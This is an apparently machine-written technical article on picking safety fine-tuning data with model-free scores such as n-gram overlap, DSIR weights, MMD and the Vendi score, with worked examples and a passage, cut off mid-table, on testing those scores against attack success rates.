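# Choosing Datasets for Safety Fine-Tuning with Model-Free Scores

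## Safety fine-tuning data and the scores used to choose it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large corpus to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or to handle them without doing harm. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which the developer adds curated datasets that pair each unsafe prompt with a refusal or a safe answer.

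Much of this material is free to download. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) counted 144 open datasets on language model safety released between June 2018 and December 2024. Most are for testing models, and only six consist of good exchanges between a user and a model created specifically for training. Developers therefore also adapt other material. For example, one training mix in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) uses the preferred answers from datasets originally made for comparing pairs of answers.

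The candidate datasets also overlap. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that two large safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. A developer who adds one to the other may get less new material than their sizes suggest.

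Training budgets are rarely large enough to include all the available data. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open family of language models, was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million prompts. Some 90,000 of these, roughly 4%, came from three safety sources. One of them, WildJailbreak, supplied 41,100 of its roughly 262,000 examples. The budget in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) is much smaller, at 10,000 records. In its balanced version, half are safety prompts, two thirds of them from WildJailbreak and one third from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both mixtures required choosing how much to take from each source and which records to include.

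A poorly chosen dataset can leave the model unsafe. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts, with or without an added attack, that the model answers harmfully. Software normally decides which answers are harmful, so the ASR depends partly on the classifier used. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) uses the majority vote of three classifiers.

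A bad choice of data can also cause over-refusal, which means the model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a small model that declined to help a student who wanted to "smash" an exam. Under *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for over-refusal, a model should answer safe prompts and, in most applications, refuse unsafe ones. The safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer. Each has an unsafe counterpart, according to *CourtGuard* (2026). Over-refusal has to be measured alongside ASR because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

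The most direct way to choose a dataset is to run a pilot fine-tune, in which the developer trains briefly on a sample of each candidate and then runs a safety evaluation. But every candidate needs its own training run, and there are far more possible mixtures than candidates. This has led to interest in scores, which are numbers that a developer can compute before training and use to rank the data.

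### What a safety example looks like

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, which contains four types of examples.

| Type of prompt | Example, in paraphrase | Response to learn | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | List all undercover agents now working abroad | Refusal, with reasons | 50,050 |
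| Direct, harmless | How to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi | Helpful answer | 50,050 |
| Disguised, harmful | A story about memory research that asks for a named patient's therapy records | Refusal | 82,728 |
| Disguised, harmless | A role-play in coded language that asks why left-handed people face bias at work | Helpful answer | 78,706 |

The disguised harmful prompts are jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request in a fiction or a set of false instructions so that the model will comply. The harmless types are meant to reduce over-refusal. They share surface features with the harmful ones (the word "eliminate", the coded role-play), and the model has to learn that these features do not make a request dangerous.

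The response matters as much as the prompt, because a developer who scored only the prompts would miss two kinds of defect. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses WildGuard, a safety classifier, to sort examples by the harmfulness of the instruction and the behaviour in the response. One of its classes contains refusals of safe instructions, which look cautious but teach the model to refuse needlessly. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a subtler defect in Tulu2Mix, a general fine-tuning dataset, where some responses open with a refusal and then comply.

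### Two decisions about the data

Choosing data for safety covers two decisions, and a score that suits one of them may be useless for the other.

The first is which safety data to train on. The candidate data is all explicitly about safety, and the developer wants the part that will teach the model most. Gupta and colleagues, for example, start from 5,000 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, keep those on which the model fails sometimes but not always, and train on the hardest half. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) instead divides a safety dataset by how closely its examples resemble the data used in later fine-tuning.

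The second decision is which of the other examples in the run, such as mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, to remove. Some of them weaken safety even though they look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier findings that this happens even with popular instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and that a small part of the data seems to be responsible. *GradShield* (2026) formalizes the task as finding a function that ranks every example in a fine-tuning dataset by its hidden harmfulness. The developer removes the highest-ranked examples and trains on the rest, aiming for a model that keeps its safety score above a set threshold and can still do the task it was fine-tuned for.

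Half of the 10,000 records in *Safety Mid-Training* are general data, including examples from Alpaca and Dolly, so a developer training on that many records would have to choose both which safety prompts to include and which general examples to leave out in the same run.

Many scores compare candidates with a reference set, a small collection of safe or harmful examples. How to interpret the result depends on whether the score is used to choose safety data or to filter general data. In a safety dataset, where harmful requests are followed by refusals, a candidate's close resemblance to a known harmful request may be a reason to keep it, because it covers a real threat. In general data, an example that has the same effect on the model as a harmful answer is a reason to remove that example. Poorly chosen safety data leaves some attacks uncovered or makes the model refuse harmless requests,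 while a poor filter discards useful training data or lets damaging examples through.

### Scoring a dataset and scoring an example

Some scores describe a whole dataset, and others describe a single example. A descriptor is a number that summarises a whole dataset, such as its mean response length, its diversity or its distance to a reference set. OpenDataArena's *Heuristic Scorers*, the documentation of a toolkit for scoring fine-tuning data, includes both kinds of score. Its compression score measures how much a single example shrinks when a standard program compresses it. Its pairwise similarity score measures how many short word sequences two examples share, averaged over all pairs, so it applies only to the dataset as a whole.

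Scoring a dataset by the mean of its examples' scores ignores how varied the examples are. If *s*(*x*) is the score of example *x*, the mean over *n* examples is (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*x*), and each term depends on one example alone. A thousand copies of one excellent refusal of a phishing request, with a score of 0.9, therefore have a mean of 0.9, while a thousand different examples spread over many kinds of harm might average 0.8. The mean ranks the copies higher, even though few people would want to train on them.

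Scoring each example separately misses redundancy, the degree to which examples in a pair or group repeat each other, and coverage, the range of requests and attacks in the whole dataset. Redundancy is a practical worry for safety data because refusals tend to follow a template. Liu and colleagues point to stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but", and WildJailbreak reuses the refusal of each direct harmful request for its disguised versions. Any one of these responses may be good, and the repetition is visible only when many are read together.

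The mean score also hardly moves if 50 examples out of 10,000 degrade safety, so it is a weak tool for deciding which records to delete. Descriptors such as diversity may help a developer rank safety sources, but they do not by themselves identify which records to delete.

A related difficulty is that the most common way of using example scores depends on several assumptions. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, describe this method as scoring every example, then taking the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. They say it assumes that more data never lowers performance, that each addition helps less than the one before, and that the examples used for guidance come from the same distribution as the final test.

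The first of these assumptions is doubtful for safety, since the second decision is needed because some data do harm, and extra refusals can raise over-refusal. Diminishing returns are also a problem. Once an example is in the training set, a near-duplicate of it is worth less, but a score computed once against a fixed reference set does not change. Methods that correct for this must account for the selected set as it grows.

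### Four levels of access

Scores also differ in what the developer must run to compute them. Yin and Rush distinguish methods based on word statistics, embeddings, perplexity (how surprising a language model finds a text) and gradients. For choosing safety data, it helps to group scores by the access they require to the model the developer intends to train, because this separates scores that depend on that model from those that don't.

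Text statistics require no neural network. They include length, compression, and counts of words and n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words). Some text statistics use a reference set. BM25, a formula from search engines, scores a candidate by the terms it shares with the reference examples. DSIR estimates how frequent each n-gram is in the reference set and in the candidate pool, and favours candidates whose wording is more typical of the reference set than of the pool.

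External-model scores come from a separate, frozen model, such as a toxicity classifier, a reward model that rates answers, or a sentence embedder. A sentence embedder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings lets a developer detect that two prompts ask for the same thing in different words, which a count of shared n-grams would miss. External-model scores don't depend on which model the developer later trains.

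Forward-pass scores depend on the model to be trained. A forward pass runs a text through that model without changing it, and the developer reads either the outputs or the hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. *DataShield* (2026) measures how far a training example shifts the hidden states along a direction associated with compliance. Gupta and colleagues instead use outputs. They have the model answer each prompt 64 times and record the share of answers that their classifiers label harmful. This score depends on both the external classifiers and the model being trained, since the same prompt can be hard for one model and easy for another.

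Gradient-based selection requires the deepest access to the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the desired response. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and each training step uses it to update the parameters. The method ranks an example by how a training step on it would change the model's loss on a reference set. In the simplest version, a developer compares the direction of the example's gradient with that of the reference examples' gradients.

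Reddy and colleagues give the main argument for using deeper access to the model. They argue that because safety-degrading examples often look harmless, a useful signal has to reflect what an example does to the model, which its text may not show. This is plausible, but some easily computed property of the text could still correlate with the damage. Determining how much the deeper access adds requires comparing scores with and without it on the same data.

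The level of access to the model can be chosen separately from the reference set. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the same safe dataset to three methods: DSIR, which counts n-grams; LESS, which compares gradients; and SEAL, which learns a selection weight for every example by optimisation.

The boundaries between these types of score are slightly blurred. Perplexity is a forward-pass score if it is computed with the model to be trained and an external-model score if it is computed with another. Developers may also save computation by computing gradients on a smaller model instead, an option that Yin and Rush analyse. This is still gradient-based selection because it estimates the effect of a training step.

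### What "model-free" means

The term "model-free" has different meanings in different sources. OpenDataArena defines its model-free scorers as ones that need no pre-trained language model, yet several of them use embeddings that the user must first compute with such a model. *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (Huang, Bilkhu and Sala) applies the term to heuristic rules and to methods that rely on downstream datasets. It contrasts these with model-based approaches such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples.

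Related terms such as "training-free" add to the confusion. *OnceSelect* (2026) applies that term to some methods that select data using a pretrained model's representations, without computing gradients. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2024) avoids the problem by grouping methods according to the tool they use: systems of indicators, trainable language models, powerful models like ChatGPT, and small models.

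For choosing safety data, a model-free score is best defined as one that does not use the model to be trained. In the strict sense, it uses no neural network at all. Text statistics, such as n-gram counts, meet the strict definition. External-model scores, such as a sentence embedder's similarity score, are model-free only in the loose sense, and a developer who relies on them also inherits the errors of the embedder or classifier. Forward-pass scores, such as the harmful rate that Gupta and colleagues compute, are not model-free because they use the model to be trained. None of these three example scores needs a gradient.

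## Dataset descriptors and how to compute them

Some descriptors are simple counts, while others need a large neural network. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai et al., 2026) timed many of them on public fine-tuning datasets for subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Counting distinct n-grams took about one second per dataset. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the embeddings of two datasets, took about five minutes, and the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, took nearly eight. A small neural classifier took only 12 seconds, so descriptors that use a neural network are not always slow. The descriptors below are listed roughly in order of how much compute they need. They all describe the data, so separate tests are needed to show whether they predict the safety of the trained model.

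### Surface statistics

The simplest descriptor is size, which a developer can count in examples or in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). The choice of unit can change how two datasets compare. Two of the six fine-tuning datasets described in *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) pair harmful requests with answers that comply. They have almost the same number of examples, 4,948 and 4,994, but one has 2.8 times as many tokens as the other.

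Mean length is the total number of tokens divided by the number of examples, *n*. A few very long texts can raise it considerably, so the median is a useful check. The table gives mean values from Pandey and colleagues for five of their datasets. The toxicity scores come from a classifier and range from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Response type-token ratio | Prompt toxicity | Response toxicity |
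|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 40.7 | 45.5 | 0.882 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| Alpaca (general) | 13.0 | 56.4 | 0.848 | 0.0016 | 0.0044 |
| Electrical engineering | 30.2 | 65.1 | 0.841 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| LLM-LAT (harmful) | 15.1 | 123 | 0.670 | 0.0292 | 0.0162 |
| Circuit-breaking (harmful) | 16.9 | 374 | 0.636 | 0.0328 | 0.0203 |

The type-token ratio (TTR) is a common measure of how varied the vocabulary is. It divides the number of different words, *V*, by the total number of words, *N*:

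TTR = *V* / *N*

The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" repeat while new words become rarer. In the table, the longer a dataset's responses, the lower its TTR, so the TTR alone cannot show whether the long responses have a poorer vocabulary.

The same problem affects whole datasets. Alpaca has a vocabulary of 131,372 words in 6.57 million tokens, a ratio of 0.02. The engineering dataset has a vocabulary of only 7,101 words, but its ratio is 0.11 because it has just 65,766 tokens. MTLD and HD-D, two of the measures that Liang and colleagues tested, depend less on length. MTLD is the average number of consecutive words it takes for the TTR to drop below a fixed level, usually 0.72. HD-D is the expected TTR of a random sample of a fixed number of words, usually 42.

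Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The readability grade formula works on ordinary prose but can fail badly on lists, tables and code, which are all common in fine-tuning data. One Alpaca response has a grade of 233, most likely because it contains a long passage without full stops, which the formula counts as one sentence of several hundred words.

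The duplicate rate is the share of examples that repeat another one:

Duplicate rate = 1 − (number of different examples) / *n*

A developer would normally lowercase the text and strip the punctuation before comparing examples. Two examples whose prompts differ by a single name still count as different, so the rate is a lower bound on the real repetition.

The share of templated refusals is the number of responses that open with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but", divided by *n*. A list of phrases written for one dataset may miss the usual wording of another. An alternative that needs no list is to report how often the most common five-word opening occurs. Both versions ignore the rest of the response, so they would count the examples in Tulu2Mix that open with a refusal and then comply.

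### Overlap between pairs of examples

The duplicate rate misses examples that are nearly the same. Average pairwise Jaccard similarity includes them. For each example *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the set of n-grams it contains. The Jaccard similarity of two examples is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(*i*, *j*) = |*Sᵢ* ∩ *Sⱼ*| / |*Sᵢ* ∪ *Sⱼ*|

The descriptor is the mean of J over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. It is 0 when no two examples share an n-gram and 1 when all examples have the same n-grams. With runs of three words, only shared phrases count, which excludes the overlap that single words such as "the" and "how" create between unrelated prompts.

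A dataset of 1,000 examples has 499,500 pairs, and one the size of WildJailbreak has about 34 billion. To avoid comparing every pair, OpenDataArena can compare a random sample of pairs or use MinHash, which reduces each example's set of n-grams to a short list of numbers (128 by default). The share of positions at which two lists match estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two examples.

Average similarity can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 5,000 distinct examples, each appearing twice, with no other overlap. Half the dataset is redundant, but only 5,000 of its 49,995,000 pairs are duplicates. The average similarity is therefore 0.0001, which looks like near-perfect diversity. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain about one duplicate pair. It therefore helps to also report the duplicate rate or each example's similarity to its nearest neighbour.

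A difference in length also limits the Jaccard similarity of two prompts. If a prompt with 10 n-grams appears word for word inside one with 100, their similarity is only 0.1.

### Relevance to a reference set: n-gram importance weights

A varied dataset can still have little to do with the harms that concern the developer. DSIR measures relevance with importance weights. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for choosing pre-training text. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses it among methods of selecting fine-tuning data.

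The method first lists an example's single words and pairs of neighbouring words. A hash function, which turns any text into a number, assigns each of these n-grams to one of 10,000 buckets. Let *zⱼ* be the number of the example's n-grams in bucket *j*. Counting over the whole reference set gives *pⱼ*, the share of its n-grams in that bucket, and counting over the candidate pool gives *qⱼ*. The weight of example *x* is its probability under the reference set divided by its probability under the pool:

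*w*(*x*) = Π (*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)^*zⱼ*, or log *w*(*x*) = Σ *zⱼ* log(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

This method treats a text as a bag of n-grams that occur independently of one another. For example, if a prompt contains "phishing", which is eight times as frequent in the reference set as in the pool, and all its other n-grams are equally frequent in both, the prompt's weight is 8. If the prompt also had ten n-grams that were slightly rarer in the reference set, each with a ratio of 0.9, its weight would fall to 8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.8.

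The second prompt asks for the same thing at greater length and gets a much lower weight. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes this as a general bias of DSIR. The log-ratios are negative on average over text from the pool, so longer documents tend to get lower totals and the method favours short ones. Taking the mean of the log-ratios instead of their sum reduces the bias. The bias matters for safety data because direct harmful requests are usually much shorter than jailbreaks.

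Small reference sets also leave many buckets empty. A hundred prompts of 15 words contain 2,900 n-grams, so at least 7,100 of the 10,000 buckets are empty. An empty bucket has *pⱼ* = 0, so an example with even one n-gram in that bucket would get a weight of zero. Developers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, but the weights then depend partly on that constant.

To describe a whole dataset, Xie and colleagues use KL reduction. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution *c* is from another distribution *p*:

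KL(*p* ‖ *c*) = Σ *pⱼ* log(*pⱼ* / *cⱼ*)

KL reduction = KL(reference ‖ random sample) − KL(reference ‖ selected data)

A developer can substitute a candidate dataset for the selected data. A positive result means the candidate's wording is closer to the reference set than a random sample from the pool would be.

All of these numbers are based on words, so a harmless question about how to "kill a process" may receive a high weight against a reference set of violent requests. They also depend on having the right reference set. Xie and colleagues tested this on eight text classification tasks by selecting data for one task and training on another. The worst choice of reference lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 6% on average.

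### Descriptors that need an embedder

The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is their dot product divided by their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The average cosine similarity over all pairs of examples within a dataset measures redundancy. The average over all pairs of a candidate example and a reference example measures relevance. If every embedding has length one, the average between two datasets is the dot product of their mean embeddings, so the developer does not need to compare the pairs one by one.

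Mean similarities are comparable only when they come from the same embedder. Many embedders give two unrelated texts a similarity well above zero, so a mean of 0.5 may indicate close agreement with one embedder and none with another. Averages over pairs also become less informative as diversity grows, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*. If a large dataset has 100 equally common kinds of request, with similarity 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, the average similarity is about 0.01. With 1,000 kinds it is about 0.001, so a tenfold increase in variety changes the average by less than 0.01.

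#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two whole distributions of embeddings. It uses a kernel, κ, which is a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings. For a candidate dataset *a₁*, …, *aₙ* and a reference set *b₁*, …, *bₘ*, the usual estimate is

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ κ(*aᵢ*, *aₖ*) + (1/*m*²) Σ κ(*bⱼ*, *bₗ*) − (2/*nm*) Σ κ(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*)

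Each sum runs over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. The first two terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the datasets have the same distribution, a candidate is on average as similar to the reference examples as it is to other candidates, and the terms cancel.

Liang and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel:

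κ(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A very small σ makes κ close to zero for any two texts that are not near-copies, while with a very large σ, MMD reflects little more than the difference between the two mean embeddings. Liang and colleagues keep σ at 1 for all datasets so that the MMD distances are comparable.

MMD measures how far a candidate dataset is from the reference set, but not how the two differ. The candidate may lack some of the reference set's requests or contain many others, and these problems need different fixes. The reference set also only approximates the attacks that the model will face. Liang and colleagues note that MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so a candidate's distance to the real attacks is at most its distance to the reference set plus the reference set's distance to those attacks. If the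 reference set consists of outdated jailbreaks, the second distance is large, and a low MMD to the reference set guarantees little about how close the candidate is to the real attacks.

#### The Vendi score

The Vendi score needs no reference set. Friedman and Dieng based it on a measure from ecology, the effective number of species in a population. The calculation begins with an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, whose entry *Kᵢⱼ* is the similarity of examples *i* and *j*, with ones on the diagonal. The similarity function must be a valid kernel, as cosine similarity is. If *λ₁*, …, *λₙ* are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

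VS = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* log *λᵢ*)

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change. The eigenvalues of *K*/*n* are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them as it does to probabilities. A term with *λᵢ* = 0 counts as zero.

A small case can be worked out by hand. Take four safety examples that form two duplicate pairs: a phishing request with its refusal, twice, and a stalking request with its refusal, twice. Let the similarity be 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. The rows of *K* are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) by *K*/4 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is half the original vector, so 0.5 is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives 0.5 again. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both give zero. The entropy is therefore

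−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2

and the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2. The four examples are as diverse as two completely different ones.

If the four examples are completely dissimilar, *K* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four eigenvalues of *K*/4 are 0.25, so the entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. If each pair consists of paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8 instead of exact copies, the eigenvalues are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is about 2.8.

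The choice of embedder also affects this score. Four unrelated prompts have a score of only 2.9 if the embedder gives every pair a similarity of 0.5. With cosine similarity, the score cannot exceed *d*, the number of values in each embedding, however many examples there are, because at most *d* eigenvalues are above zero. Finding the eigenvalues of an *n* × *n* matrix takes time proportional to *n*³, but a *d* × *d* matrix built from the embeddings has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so using it makes the time grow only in proportion to *n*.

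Adding data can lower the score. Friedman and Dieng give a formula for merging datasets that have nothing in common, in which *H* is the entropy of their relative sizes, *pᵢ*:

VS(merged) = exp(*H*) × Π VSᵢ^*pᵢ*

Suppose a varied dataset has a score of 50, and the developer adds a repetitive one that is nine times as large and has a score of 2. The merged dataset has a score of 3.8, even though it contains every example from the varied one. The low score reflects what the model would mostly be trained on, and is a poor guide to which requests the dataset contains.

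*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) deals with part of this problem by adding a setting, the order *q*, that controls how much common items count:

VS_*q* = exp(log(Σ *λᵢ*^*q*) / (1 − *q*))

As *q* approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary score. As *q* goes to infinity, it approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For 100 examples, of which 51 are copies of one refusal and the other 49 are all different, the score is about 32 at order 0.5, 13 at order 1 and 2 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends infinite order for detecting duplication and orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, since these lower orders give more weight to rare items.

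A dataset can score high on diversity without being useful, because random noise is also diverse. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) found in experiments on image data that pushing the Vendi score very high made it a poor predictor of the trained model's accuracy. They computed similarity from gradients, and results may differ for safety text.

### Toxicity and harm-category shares

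A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, and the descriptor is either the mean score or the share of texts above a threshold. Pandey and colleagues used Toxic-BERT, a small classifier that detects abusive language, but harmful advice is often polite. For example, one response in LLM-LAT answers a request for a car-theft manual with a numbered list of steps. The responses in both harmful datasets have a mean toxicity of about 0.02 or less, which looks almost harmless on its own. That is still around four times Alpaca's mean, so the score was more useful here for ranking the datasets than for judging any one of them.

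Harm-category shares describe coverage. A classifier assigns each prompt to a category such as fraud, violence or self-harm, and the share of category *k* is

*cₖ* = (number of prompts in category *k*) / *n*

A developer can reduce the category shares *cₖ* to one number by computing the effective number of categories, exp(−Σ *cₖ* log *cₖ*). This equals the Vendi score when similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories. Four categories with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an effective number of 2.6.

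These shares depend heavily on the list of categories. The shares of two datasets are comparable only if the same classifier labels both, since one publisher's "fraud" may include phishing while another puts it under "cybercrime". A new kind of harm has no category of its own, and the classifier may put it in the wrong one. The shares also don't measure variety within a category.

### Two datasets that rank differently

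For example, a developer might want a model to refuse to help with cybercrime. The reference set has two prompts, a request for a message that impersonates a bank and a request for a program that steals stored passwords. The developer has two candidate datasets, each with four examples.

The cybercrime dataset contains "Write an email posing as a bank" twice and "Make malware that steals saved passwords" twice. Each of these two requests has its own refusal that explains the harm, and the duplicates repeat that refusal. The mixed dataset contains the bank request once, along with "Forge my doctor's signature", "Find where this woman lives" and "Smuggle cigarettes through customs". The response to all four is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

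To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume an ideal embedder that gives a similarity of 1 to pairs of texts with the same meaning and 0 to all other pairs, and we use this similarity as the kernel for MMD.

| Descriptor | Cybercrime dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prompt length, in words | 6.5 | 5 |
| Mean response length, in words | 11.5 | 8 |
| Duplicate rate, prompts | 50% | 0% |
| Duplicate rate, responses | 50% | 75% |
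| Templated refusals | 0% | 100% |
| Average pairwise Jaccard similarity, prompts | 0.33 | 0 |
| Share of cybercrime prompts | 100% | 25% |
| Mean cosine similarity to reference set, prompts | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| MMD to reference set, prompts | 0 | 0.71 |
| Vendi score, prompts | 2 | 4 |
| Vendi score, responses | 2 | 1 |

The cybercrime dataset ranks higher on relevance because its MMD is lower. Its average similarity is 0.5 within the dataset, 0.5 within the reference set and 0.5 between the two, so MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The same averages for the mixed dataset are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, so MMD² = 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.5, which gives an MMD of 0.71. The mixed dataset ranks higher on prompt diversity, with a Vendi score of 4 compared with 2 for the cybercrime dataset.

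The cybercrime dataset has a perfect MMD even though half of it is redundant, because it repeats both requests equally often and so keeps their proportions the same as in the reference set. Mean cosine similarity can fail to show that a topic is missing. A dataset with four copies of the bank request would also have a mean of 0.5, although it contains no malware requests. Its MMD would be 0.71, the same as the mixed dataset's.

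The better ranking depends on the model. If the model already refuses most harmful requests and fails only on cybercrime, relevance is the better guide, and the developer can delete the duplicates first. For a model with no safety training, the wider range of the mixed dataset may be more useful.

### Why prompts and responses need separate descriptors

The table also shows that which dataset is more diverse depends on whether the developer measures prompts or responses. The mixed dataset has more varied prompts but less varied responses. A single score for the joined text would combine the two, and the longer half would usually dominate. In the circuit-breaking dataset, responses make up about 96% of the tokens in an average example, so a word count over the joined text describes almost entirely the responses.

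Software does not always separate instructions from responses. OpenDataArena's Jaccard scorer joins the instruction, any further input and the response into one text. Its embedding script does the same by default, but the usage example in its documentation leaves out the response. Two diversity scores from the same toolkit can therefore be computed from different text, so a developer should check which fields went into each.

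The desirable value may also differ between prompts and responses. In a safety dataset, high toxicity is usually a defect in the responses but can be desirable in the prompts, because the model needs to learn from realistic abuse. Averaging the two scores would make a dataset of hateful prompts with calm refusals look much like one of mild prompts with hateful answers.

It may be worth computing a separate descriptor for the start of the response. Li and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with a safe one and an unsafe one, token by token, and found the strongest shifts towards the unsafe model in the first few tokens of the response. A model begins to refuse or comply in those tokens, and an average over several hundred tokens would obscure these early shifts.

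Descriptors computed from prompts alone or responses alone don't measure whether each response suits its prompt. Shuffling all the responses in a dataset would leave these descriptors unchanged, even though harmless questions might now have refusals and harmful ones might have helpful answers. Detecting this requires a measure computed over prompt-response pairs, such as the share of harmless prompts whose response is a refusal.

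### Adjusting for size

Many descriptors change with the size of a dataset even when its character stays the same. The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of examples, *n*, so larger datasets can score higher. Bilmes and colleagues compared subsets of 5%, 10% and 20% of an image dataset and found that the score separated them almost entirely by size. Yet some 5% subsets produced more accurate models than some 20% subsets.

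Dividing the score by *n* does not solve the problem. A dataset with 100 equally common kinds of request has a score of 100 whether it contains 1,000 examples or 10,000. After division, the smaller dataset gets 0.1 and the larger one 0.01, although they are equally diverse.

MMD has the opposite bias and makes small datasets look further from the reference set than they are. The usual estimate includes each example's similarity to itself, which is always 1 with a Gaussian kernel. As a result, two random samples of *n* and *m* examples from the same source have an expected MMD² above zero, by up to 1/*n* + 1/*m*. With 5,000 examples in each, this adds at most 0.0004. With 100 candidate examples and 5,000 reference examples, it can add 0.01, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.1 between samples from the same source.

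The simplest remedy is to compare samples of equal size. The developer picks a sample size no larger than the smallest candidate dataset, draws that many examples at random from each dataset, and computes the descriptor, repeating the process several times to see how much the result varies. Liang and colleagues draw 5,000 examples per dataset for MMD. For vocabulary measures such as the TTR, the samples should have the same number of words, since samples with the same number of examples can differ greatly in length.

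Whether a sample of a few thousand is large enough for the Vendi score depends on the kernel. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) examined samples of under 10,000, the usual size in practice because larger ones take too much computation. At these sizes, the score converged with kernels that have a finite number of dimensions, such as cosine similarity, but not with a Gaussian kernel. Gaussian-kernel scores therefore depend on the sample size as well as the dataset, which is another reason to keep the sample size fixed.

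Duplicate rates are an exception and need to be computed on the full dataset. Suppose each example in a dataset of 100,000 occurs twice, giving a duplicate rate of 50%. In a random sample of 5,000, most examples will appear only once, and the duplicate rate will be only about 2.5%.

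## Testing whether a descriptor predicts safety after training

To test whether a descriptor predicts safety, researchers need to fine-tune the same model on several datasets, measure each resulting model's ASR, and check whether it correlates with the descriptor. Pandey and colleagues did this with thirteen descriptors. Some of their correlations look strong, but they come from only six datasets, two of which consist of openly harmful answers.

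### Six datasets and three attacks

Pandey and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the five datasets whose lengths and toxicity appear in the previous section, and another on a cybersecurity dataset of 476 examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They stopped each run when the loss fell to 1.3, so that all the models would be trained to a similar level.

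They then attacked each model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which all use the model's gradients to search for wording that makes it comply. Each attack covered 80 harmful requests about crime, dangerous chemicals, copyright, cybercrime and manipulation. They used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard test suite for harmful behaviour, to judge the answers.

| Training data | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average ASR |
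|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
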